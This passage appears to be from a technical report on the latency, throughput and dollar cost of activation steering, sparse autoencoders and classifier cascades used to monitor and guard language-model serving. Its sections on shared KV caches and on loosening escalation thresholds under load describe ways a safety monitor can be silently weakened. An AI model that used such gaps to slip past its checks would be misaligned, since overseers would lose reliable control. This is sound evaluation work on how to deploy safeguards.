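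In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) report larger losses for a 1.5B model on an A6000 GPU. They used vectors of zeros, which require the same computation as real ones but leave the replies unchanged. The table shows the throughput loss calculated from their results, for replies of up to 128 tokens (short) and up to 2,048 (long).

| Steering | One request, short | One request, long | Full batch, short | Full batch, long |
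|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10.6% | 13.6% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| All 28 layers | 21.3% | 16.2% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors, all layers | 34.4% | 23.0% | 18.9% | 9.4% |

For most settings, the loss is smaller with a full batch, as expected when most of the overhead is a fixed delay per step. But the unsteered baseline was probably slow. vLLM took almost 15 milliseconds per token for a single request without steering, although an A6000 can read this model's weights in about 4 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues' sample code turns CUDA graphs off, so the baseline may have run in eager mode too.

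Blum and colleagues compared EasySteer's eager mode with vLLM using CUDA graphs. For four steering methods on Llama-3.1-8B, EasySteer reduced throughput by 56% to 82%, while their own system, OrigaMI, reduced it by at most 6%. EasySteer has since added a mode that runs simple vectors inside the CUDA graph, with overhead about as low as OrigaMI's. More complex steering still splits the graph and can reduce throughput by up to 39%.

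### Triggers, sparse autoencoders and second passes

Some methods do much more than add a fixed vector. The table gives their estimated overhead per decode step for the earlier worked example, the 8B model on an H100. All rows assume that CUDA graphs stay on.

| Method | Added work | One request (4.82 ms step) | 64 requests (7.66 ms step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector, one layer | One small kernel | 0.03% | 0.02% |
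| Fixed vector, all 32 layers | 32 small kernels | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Trigger at one layer, steering at nine | 10 small kernels | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | Reading 537 MB of weights | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Second pass in the same batch | One more row and KV cache per request | 0.9% | 38% |
| Second pass run separately | A whole extra step | 100% | 100% |

The figures for small kernels include launches and memory traffic but not the minimum running time of a kernel. If each kernel takes another 3 microseconds, steering all layers adds 2.9% with one request and 1.9% with 64 requests, which is closer to what Blum and colleagues measured.

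In triggered steering, a classifier decides whether to apply the vector. One method Blum and colleagues tested compares the activations at layer 12 with a stored direction and, if they are similar enough, adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23. The decision stays in GPU memory, where the later kernels read it. Those kernels run whether or not the vector is applied, so triggered steering takes slightly longer than steering the same layers all the time.

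A trigger written as an ordinary Python "if" is much slower because, as SGLang's *Breakable CUDA Graph* explains, a CUDA graph can't record this kind of branch. The server must leave the graph at that point or run entirely in eager mode.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features that people can often interpret, most of them zero. Two different methods are called SAE steering. A developer can pick one feature in advance and use its direction as a fixed vector, which adds no more time than any other steering vector. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) therefore groups SAEs with the methods of negligible overhead. A developer can also run the SAE at every step, so that the change to the activations depends on which features are active. An SAE with 32,768 features for an 8B model has 268 million weights, and the GPU has to read them all at each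 step.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) measured the second method on diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps. With one sample at a time, running SAEs made generation 5% to 51% slower, while a fixed vector added almost nothing. *Dr. No* (2026) reports an overhead of 1.0% for a model that answers questions about images. This overhead was 8 milliseconds over ten questions, less than the standard deviation of 11 to 12 milliseconds between rounds, so the test shows only that the overhead was at most a few percent.

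On a full server, an SAE's memory use can reduce throughput more than its computation does. Blum and colleagues ran five SAEs alongside a 70B model. The SAEs took up 11.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs. Turning off their kernels raised the rate of completed requests by 12%. Giving their memory back to the KV cache raised it by another 20%, because the server could then process about 50 long requests at once instead of 35. These SAEs only read activations, and steering with them would take additional work.

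Overhead is easiest to misjudge for methods that need a second forward pass. SteerVLM (2025) runs the model once without steering to get activations for comparison, and attributes most of its added latency to that pass. If the server runs both passes in one batch, it reads the weights once for both, and decoding a single request slows by less than 1%. With 64 requests, the second set of KV caches makes each decode step 38% longer. Including the second prefill, GPU time per request rises by 3% with one request and by 67% with 64.

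Other methods add computation only at the start of a request. HyperSteer uses a second network to compute a vector for each request, and *Beyond Steering Vector* reports a prefill overhead of 3.20× for its method on a 9B model. If this means that prefill takes 3.2 times as long, the same ratio would add 71 milliseconds per request in the worked example. That is 5% of the GPU time for a request served alone, but at a batch size of 64 it would more than double the GPU time per request.

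### AUSteer and tests with one request

Most papers on steering methods time one request at a time, if they report speed at all. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents AUSteer, is an example. AUSteer selects at most 100 individual activations and multiplies each by its own factor, whereas most competing methods change hundreds or thousands. The test ran Gemma2-9B on an H100 over seven sets of questions.

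| Method | Total time | Time per sample | Increase in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53 min 12 s | 0.45 s | |
| ITI | 59 min 29 s | 0.50 s | 11.8% |
| SADI | 55 min 5 s | 0.47 s | 3.5% |
| AUSteer | 54 min 41 s | 0.46 s | 2.8% |

Feng and colleagues also give standard deviations of 0.005 to 0.01 seconds per sample over five trials. AUSteer's increase in time over the unsteered model is large enough to be real, but the gap between AUSteer and SADI is too small to distinguish from noise. All four configurations used 18 gigabytes of GPU memory, so steering needed little or no extra. The results show that this implementation slows the model by about 3% for a single user.

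The timing differences don't show that changing fewer activations saves time. They probably come from the programs that carry out each method, since even 4,096 activations take only nanoseconds to read and write. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary steering in the Transformers library caused a much larger slowdown on an H100, from about 10 to 15 milliseconds per token. The gap widened at a batch size of 16, so it wasn't just a fixed delay.

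The 3% can't be applied to a production server either. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured Qwen3-8B on an H100 at 24 tokens per second with one request at a time in Transformers, 654 with batches of 32, and 13,392 in vLLM. At 24 tokens per second, each token takes about 41 milliseconds, so a steering program that adds 1 millisecond per step would lengthen the step by only 2.4%. The same millisecond would lengthen the 7.66-millisecond step of the worked example by 13%.

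A batched test of AUSteer would run Gemma2-9B in vLLM on the same GPU, with CUDA graphs on, at batch sizes of 1, 8, 64 and 256. It needs four configurations:

1. The server without steering, with fixed reply lengths.
2. AUSteer with every factor set to 1, which does all the work but changes nothing, and the same fixed lengths.
3. AUSteer with its real factors on half of the requests and different settings for different users, again with fixed lengths.
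4. AUSteer with its real factors and natural reply lengths, compared with an unsteered run that also has natural lengths.

The difference in time between the first two configurations is how long the steering operation takes. In the third, the tester should also check that unsteered users get the same replies as before, apart from small rounding differences. A load test would then measure how much capacity is lost at a given latency target.

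### Steered and unsteered caches

Steering a layer changes the keys and values that every later layer computes. Two requests with the same text but different steering therefore need different KV cache entries for those later layers. The entries for earlier layers are identical, but each vLLM cache block covers all layers, so the server can't easily share only those.

vLLM's prefix cache is designed around token IDs, according to a reply in the forum thread *Customize prefix caching*. If a plug-in doesn't add its steering settings to the cache lookup, an unsteered request can reuse keys and values from a steered one. The reverse can also happen, which would weaken a safety intervention without any error message. Blum and colleagues list this as a limitation of OrigaMI, which doesn't support different applications for requests that share a cached prefix. To find such errors, a tester can send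 the same prompt with and without steering, in both orders, and compare the replies with those from an empty cache.

Keeping the caches separate is safe but reduces sharing. If every user in the worked example has a different steering strength, users can't share the 900 cached prompt tokens, and GPU time per request at a batch size of 64 rises from 39 back to 68 milliseconds. With 100 common settings, most requests could still reuse a cached copy, but the server would need to store 100 copies of the cached prompt, which takes 11.8 gigabytes. A test that steers every request the same way would miss both effects.

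Steering only the reply avoids most of the problem, because all users can share the cached entries for the unsteered prompt. But in a chat, each steered reply becomes part of the next prompt, and the reply's cached entries still depend on the steering settings. Belitsky and colleagues propose changing the stored keys and values of a single prompt token, once, after prefill. Decode then ran at its normal speed of about 10 milliseconds per token. The server would need a private copy of the block that holds this token, but could share the blocks before it.

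### Longer and shorter replies

Steering can change reply length far more than it changes time per token. Xu and colleagues steered two reasoning models away from needless reflection. On two sets of mathematics problems, replies became 13% to 40% shorter, and accuracy improved in three of the four cases. With short prompts and long replies, GPU time per request would fall by nearly the same percentage.

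Belitsky and colleagues instead aimed to make models reason step by step. Their method barely increased the time per token, but it lengthened Llama-3.1-8B's average reply from 156 to 297 tokens. With the prompt length and batch of 64 from the worked example, this would raise GPU time per request by about a third. The longer replies would also take up more of the KV cache.

A safety vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests will probably shorten its replies to them, but it could lengthen or shorten replies to ordinary requests. Overly strong steering can also make a model repeat itself. In one of Belitsky and colleagues' experiments, half of the replies repeated the same opening word in a loop. On a server, such a reply could continue until it reached the length limit, so the tester should report the share of replies that reach the limit as well as the average length.

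## Costing a cascade and converting results into hardware and money

The average cost per request of a two-stage cascade is

C = c1 + p × c2

where c1 is the cost of the first stage, p is the share of traffic it escalates, and c2 is the cost of the second stage for each case it receives. All the costs must be in the same unit, which can be operations, GPU time or money. Any further stage adds its own cost, multiplied by the share of all traffic that reaches it.

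Cunningham and colleagues use this formula in their study of representation re-use. They assume that harmful requests are a negligible share of real traffic, so they measure p only on harmless requests. This makes p the first stage's false-alarm rate.

Their second stage is a classifier as large as the served model, so c2 is 100% of the served model's compute. If the operator wants to keep the total under 5%, the formula gives the share of traffic that each possible first stage can escalate:

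| First stage | c1 (% of the served model) | Share it can escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with a running average | 0.1 | 4.9% |
| Smallest separate classifier | 0.6 | 4.4% |
| Next-smallest separate classifier | 2 | 3% |
| Linear probe that reads an added question | 3 | 2% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | 0.75% |

In the study, the retrained layer was generally the better first stage, but the running-average probe did best below a total cost of 5% because it left almost the whole budget for the second stage. Both cost less than a tenth as much as running the large classifier on everything, without a significant loss of detection performance. Some values of c1 are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the models' dimensions confidential.

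### Four versions of Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compare how much compute four guard systems use. Three of them use classifiers that Anthropic trained from versions of Claude Haiku, its small model. The fourth adds a probe on the served model.

| System | What it runs | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | A Haiku 3.5 classifier on prompts and a smaller one on replies | 100% |
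| Exchange classifier | A Haiku 3.5 classifier on prompts and replies together | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | A small classifier on everything, then a Haiku 4.5 classifier on about 10% | 27.8% |
| Production system | A linear probe on everything, then a Haiku 4.5 classifier on about 5.5% | 3.5% |

The two-stage cascade can be used to check the formula. Its first stage uses about a third as much compute as its second, so with c2 set to 1 and an escalation rate of 0.10, the total is 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Halving the escalation rate would therefore reduce the total by only 12%, while halving the first stage's compute would reduce it by 38%.

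The formula also links this system to the production system. If 0.433 × c2 equals 27.8, then c2 is about 64 on the table's scale. Escalating 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses that much compute gives 3.5, which matches the reported figure and leaves nothing for the probe. The 3.5% was therefore probably calculated by assuming the probe uses no compute, rather than measured on busy servers. However, the published figures don't all agree. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the newer Haiku classifier alone uses a third of the exchange classifier's compute, which would make c2 about 50.

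The production system needs 3.5% of the compute that the last-generation guard system needed, not 3.5% of the served model's compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the absolute figures. The original 2025 system added 23.7% to compute costs (23% in the paper), and the new one adds roughly 1% when applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. These figures are roughly consistent with the 3.5%, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%, although the two sets may not refer to the same served model.

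The 1% also depends on the size of the served model. For a smaller served model that needed a fifth of the compute per token, the same second stage would add about 5%. The 5.5% escalation rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, not Opus traffic.

The escalation rate in production was 5.5%, higher than one offline result might suggest. On a test dataset, a cascade of a probe and a Haiku classifier used a hundredth of the compute of the Haiku classifier alone, which implies that it escalated about 1% of cases. Escalating 5.5% of cases reduces compute only 18-fold.

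If the probe's overhead isn't zero, it may be larger than that of everything else in the production system. The Iris Cyber Probe lowered a busy server's throughput by 4.8% when it shared a GPU with the main model. If Anthropic's probe did the same, serving the same traffic would take about 5% more hardware, five times the 1% reported for the whole system. The published compute figures aren't enough to determine whether its actual overhead is higher or lower.

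### The Gemini probe cascade

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade that screens prompts for cyber misuse. A probe scores every prompt and classifies those with very low or very high scores. A language model with a classification prompt classifies the rest. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, so the average cost per prompt, C, is almost exactly p × c2, where p is the fraction of prompts sent to the language model and c2 is the language model's cost per prompt.

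With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, one version of the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The formula implies that this version sent about 2% of the work to Flash. The version with the fewest errors sends 8%, which would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone, but an appendix lists its deferral rate as about 3%, which would cost about a thirty-third as much. This discrepancy changes the cost far more than any plausible error in the probe's arithmetic would. The error bars of most versions overlap, so it isn't clear that sending more than 2% of the work to Flash improves accuracy.

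The paper also describes how to choose the two thresholds for a given budget. The developer starts by sending every case to the language model, then moves cases to the probe from both ends of the score range, always choosing those that add the least error per call saved. If the budget falls between two settings, the operator can randomly split traffic between them. For example, escalating 2% of cases in half the traffic and 8% in the other half costs the same as escalating 5% of all cases.

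This procedure counts every call equally, which works only if the prompts have similar lengths. One of the paper's test sets has prompts that average more than 900,000 tokens, and each takes at least a hundred times as much work to process as a short prompt. When lengths vary this much, p should be the escalated share of the second stage's work, not the share of requests.

Hidden reasoning can distort c2 too. In the comparison between Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cost estimate leaves out Pro's thinking tokens. Thinking was set to the minimum of 128 tokens, but Pro often wrote many more. The omission doesn't change the conclusion that Flash gave the better trade-off at every cost, but it would matter to an operator who used the estimate to plan hardware for Pro.

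### A cascade that costs 20%

A cascade that starts with a probe can still have a total overhead well above 1%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a cascade that monitors the company's own training runs, evaluations and internal use of tools. Activation classifiers run on every token the model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, each using more compute than the one before. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute, with substantial variation between workloads.

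The investigators probably account for most of the difference from Anthropic's figure. They examine tool actions, the model's available reasoning and the full sequence of activity, whereas Anthropic's second stage classifies one exchange. To take a hypothetical case, if investigating a session took four times as much compute as the session itself, escalating 5% of sessions would be enough to reach a 20% overhead.

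According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said that the 20% figure reflects internal research and that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers. The figure is therefore not an estimate for public chat traffic. Anthropic's 1% has a similar limit, since it doesn't cover long agent sessions with tools.

### When an average of 5% becomes 20% at peak

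The formula gives an average, but an operator has to buy or rent enough hardware for the busiest period. Escalations often come in bursts. They may rise when a new customer works in a field such as toxicology or network security, where harmless requests look suspicious, or when an update to the first stage suddenly raises its false-alarm rate.

The 8B model from the earlier worked example takes 68 milliseconds of GPU time per request at a batch size of 64, so a service with 1,000 requests per second needs about 68 H100s for it. Suppose the first stage of the cascade is a probe that takes no time, and the second is a separate 8B guard that reads each escalated conversation in 42 milliseconds. If the probe escalates 5% of requests, the guard adds an average of 2.1 milliseconds per request, or 3.1% of the main model's GPU time.

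Now suppose the escalation rate is 4.35% for 23 hours of the day and 20% for the remaining hour, which still averages 5%. The number of GPUs the guard needs is

GPUs = requests per second × p × seconds per check / highest acceptable utilisation

The table assumes that the guard can run at up to 65% of its maximum rate before queues become too long.

| | At the average rate (5%) | In the peak hour (20%) |
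|---|---|---|
| Escalated requests per second | 50 | 200 |
| GPUs at full utilisation | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| GPUs needed at 65% utilisation | 4 | 13 |
| Share of the main model's GPUs | 6% | 19% |

The operator needs 13 extra GPUs, about six times as many as one would estimate from the 3.1%. These GPUs are busy only 16% of the time, averaged over the day.

Four GPUs could complete 95 checks per second, which would be enough for most of the day. In the peak hour, 200 requests arrive each second, so after one minute about 6,300 would be queued, and a new one would wait more than a minute for its verdict.

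An operator can reduce this cost by giving the guard's GPUs other work in quiet hours, such as offline jobs that can stop at short notice. The operator can also move GPUs from the main model to the guard, if the main model has spare capacity when the guard needs it. Some operators may prefer to raise the escalation threshold when the queue grows, or to release replies before their checks finish. These last two options save hardware by weakening the check, so a tester should record how often they happen during a load test.

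### Small batches, idle replicas and long conversations

The value of c2 also changes with load, especially for a guard that writes out its reasoning. If the 8B guard writes 300 tokens after reading a conversation, each check takes about 81 milliseconds of GPU time in a batch of 64, but about 1.5 seconds when run alone.

One main-model GPU completes about 15 requests per second and escalates about 0.7 per second to the guard. If the guard served only this GPU, these checks would keep it busy almost constantly, because it would rarely have more than one or two to run together. An estimate from a benchmark with full batches would be far too low, at 6% of a guard GPU. Sending escalations from many servers to the same guard avoids this by filling the batches.

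Reliability requirements can prevent the operator from pooling all copies of the guard in one place. If the operator runs the service in five regions and wants two copies in each, in case one fails, it needs ten copies however few requests are escalated. With one GPU per copy, that takes ten GPUs, compared with the 2.1 the formula gives. A larger guard that needs four GPUs per copy would take 40, more than half as many as the main model uses.

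Long conversations can raise c2 even more. When the first stage escalates a conversation for the first time, the second stage has no KV cache for it and must process the whole conversation from the beginning.

With prefix caching, the main model in the earlier AgentX example processes only about 1,400 of a request's 142,000 input tokens. If the first stage escalates 5% of such requests and the guard processes the whole input each time, the guard averages 7,100 tokens per request, five times as many as the main model. Even a guard a quarter of the main model's size would do more prefill arithmetic than the main model. Including attention makes the ratio higher.

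Keeping the guard's cache after the first escalation helps when a session has many escalations. A load test should therefore use complete sessions in which escalations cluster as they do in production. Picking 5% of requests at random to escalate would spread them over too many sessions and understate the benefit of keeping the cache.

Escalation also delays only a small fraction of requests, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so the median latency can miss it.

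### From throughput to cost per token

A server's cost per token is its hourly cost divided by the number of tokens it produces per hour. If all the GPUs cost the same, the effect of a safety intervention is

cost ratio = GPU ratio / throughput ratio

Both ratios compare the guarded system with the baseline. The table applies this comparison to the Iris Cyber Probe at 64 users, where each engine (a copy of the main model) ran on four B300 GPUs.

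| Where the probe runs | GPU ratio | Throughput ratio | Change in cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one of the engine's four GPUs | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0.952 | +5.0% |
| On a fifth GPU | 5/4 = 1.25 | 0.994 | +25.8% |
| On one extra GPU for eight engines | 33/32 = 1.03 | 0.994 (assumed) | +3.7% |

The fifth GPU almost eliminates the loss of throughput but raises the cost per token by about 25%. Sharing that GPU among eight engines would bring the increase below 4%, if it can handle the load from all eight.

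Alfano and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and their settings suggest that it would need some work. They limited the scorer, the program that runs the probe, to 512 streams. Their test allowed each engine up to two running requests per user, so eight engines with 64 users each could run up to 1,024 requests at once. Prompts could also cause congestion. The engines processed them in pieces of up to 16,384 tokens. The activations for a piece that large take about 168 megabytes in a two-byte format, and several engines may send that much at the same time.

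On these figures, a separate scorer is cheaper than a shared GPU when at least six engines use it. But part of the 4.8% loss was probably an artifact of the measurement window. If the true loss was 4%, the scorer needs at least eight engines to be cheaper. The difference in cost is then so small that latency may be a better basis for choosing between them.

An operator who has promised a maximum latency should replace the throughput ratio with the ratio of capacities at that latency. The shared probe raised the median time to first token by a third, so its cost could be well above 5% under a strict latency limit.

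If the guard runs on a different type of GPU, the ratio of hourly costs replaces the GPU ratio. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied rental prices of $10.85 per hour for a B300 and $9.52 for a B200 in late November. Using a B200 as the fifth GPU would reduce the increase in cost per token from 25.8% to 22.7%.

Adding one H100 to each engine would reduce the increase in cost per token much further, to about 7%. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a rental price of $2.74 an hour from an index of actual transactions in mid-October. The Iris probe has 350,000 parameters, so an H100 may well be fast enough, but the activations would probably have to travel over a network to another machine, which could delay the scores.

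### Blocked and regenerated replies

The cost ratio above treats every generated token as useful. If the server discards a share w of them because a guard blocked the reply, the ratio becomes

cost ratio = GPU ratio / (throughput ratio × (1 − w))

If the throughput figures count only delivered tokens, the operator should leave out the last factor to avoid counting the loss twice. The Iris load test used synthetic text and didn't act on the scores, so its throughput doesn't include any such loss.

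Suppose the server discards 1% of replies after writing them in full, and generates a new reply each time. With the shared Iris probe, the cost per delivered token then goes up by 6.1% instead of 5.0%. A steering method or guard that forces more retries could easily add more cost through discarded text than through its own computation.

Anthropic's production system refused 0.05% of queries, so this factor is tiny. Even if the main model had written every blocked reply in full and every user had tried again, the extra work would have been about 0.05%.

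When a system blocks a request also affects its cost. In the 8B example, a guard that rejects a prompt before prefill saves all 68 milliseconds of the main model's GPU time, while one that rejects it after prefill saves only the 36 milliseconds of decode. An operator may count these savings when comparing total bills, but dividing the bill by delivered tokens or answered requests keeps a system that refuses too often from looking efficient.

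### Putting a price on it

A service with eight four-GPU engines would use 32 B300s. At $10.85 per GPU-hour, they would cost $347 per hour, or about $3.04 million for a year of continuous use. Serving the same traffic with the probe would add about $153,000 a year if the probe shares the engines' GPUs, $783,000 if each engine gets a fifth GPU, and $114,000 if one scorer serves all eight engines.

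In this service, each percentage point of throughput is worth about $30,000 a year. The throughput of unmonitored servers in the Iris test drifted by up to 1.4%, or $43,000 a year. That is more than the $39,000 difference between the shared GPUs and the single scorer, so the operator would need more repeated runs before choosing between them on price. The $783,000 option is clearly more expensive even with this drift.

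By the same method, a million output tokens from the 8B model cost about 17.3 cents, including the prefill of their prompts, on an H100 at $2.74 per hour with a batch size of 64. The 1B guard from the worked example adds 7.7%, or 1.3 cents. These figures assume the GPUs are never idle, so a real service would pay more.

Rental prices vary more than most of the safety-check overheads. For the same week in October, EconoTimes reports a preliminary median advertised price of $3.53 for an H100, 29% above the transaction index. At that price, the million tokens cost 22.3 cents and the guard adds 1.7 cents. The guard's share is 7.7% at either price. A tester should publish that percentage and the number of GPUs along with any dollar figure, so readers can apply their own prices.

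Small services also have to buy capacity in steps. The 5% for the shared Iris probe comes to 1.6 GPUs for a service with 32, but each engine needs four GPUs. If the service was already full, it would have to add a ninth engine, which costs $380,000 a year and raises the bill by 12.5%. If the eight engines had 5% spare capacity, the probe would add nothing to the bill until traffic grew. A service with 800 GPUs would need 11 more engines, an increase of 5.5%, which is close to the calculated 5%.
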